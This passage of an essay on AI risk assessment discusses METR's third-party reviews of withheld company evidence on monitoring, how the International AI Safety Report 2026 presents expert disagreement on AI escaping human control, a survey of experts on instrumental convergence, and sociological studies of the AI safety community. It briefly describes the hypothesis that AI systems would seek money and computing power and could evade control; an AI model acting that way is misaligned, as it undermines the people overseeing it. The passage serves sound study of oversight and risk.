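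An outsider who has read the withheld text can help by telling readers whether it would change their minds, and in which direction. METR did this in October when it reported that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, apart from the removals it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements reveal no secrets, but their value depends on whether people trust the outsider.

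### How scientists report their disagreements

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was written for governments and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It mostly summarises published research, so readers can look up the studies behind its statements, which is rarely possible with a company's internal tests.

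Bengio and colleagues state disagreements openly instead of averaging them. On jobs, they report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They add that early evidence showed no effect on total employment, but some decline in demand for new workers in occupations such as writing. A minister can see what the two sides disagree about and what evidence would favour one of them. This is close to what Andy Stirling wanted from expert committees.

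The method works less well for the risk that AI systems might escape human control. The experts agreed that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at some of them, and they reported widely differing views on the likelihood of escape. "Some experts" could mean half the field or three people, and a government might act differently in the two cases. A count would help readers avoid mistaking a small minority for an even split, though it would not settle who is right. The report also dates quickly. It predates the summer's cyber tests and incidents, so its description of "current" systems no longer fits the best ones.

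In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the source of the disagreement. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like money and computing power. Some experts who dismiss the danger may therefore never have heard one of the main arguments for it. Others may know the argument under another name, or might reject it if they heard it.

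### The people who study AI safety

Sociologists have studied where AI safety's arguments and experts came from. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community that grew out of the study of human extinction and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They argued that four of its activities supported one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The community recruited people through the forums, then read and funded their research. Members later moved into companies, universities and government, and took their ideas with them.

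This history is useful and helps explain why METR's staff know so many people at the companies they review, but it doesn't show that the community's claims are false. Nuclear engineers also trained together and worked for one another, and some of their calculations were right. Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave a broader picture of the field in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), though not as a reply to Ahmed and colleagues. They reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of work on practical problems, such as making systems harder to fool, that doesn't depend on any view about extinction. The two studies looked in different places, and a study that starts from the forums will find a closer community than one that starts from the journals.

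Social ties could bias a reviewer in either direction. Many critics of AI safety worry that a community formed around the fear of catastrophe might exaggerate the risk, in which case METR's finding that the risk was low is more convincing than the same finding from a sceptic. Gyges worries about friendships with the staff of AI companies, which could lead a reviewer to understate the risk and would make the finding less convincing. Neither bias can be measured from outside, so it helps that METR publishes its criticisms of the evidence as well as its verdict, because readers can assess those criticisms without knowing about its employees' social ties.
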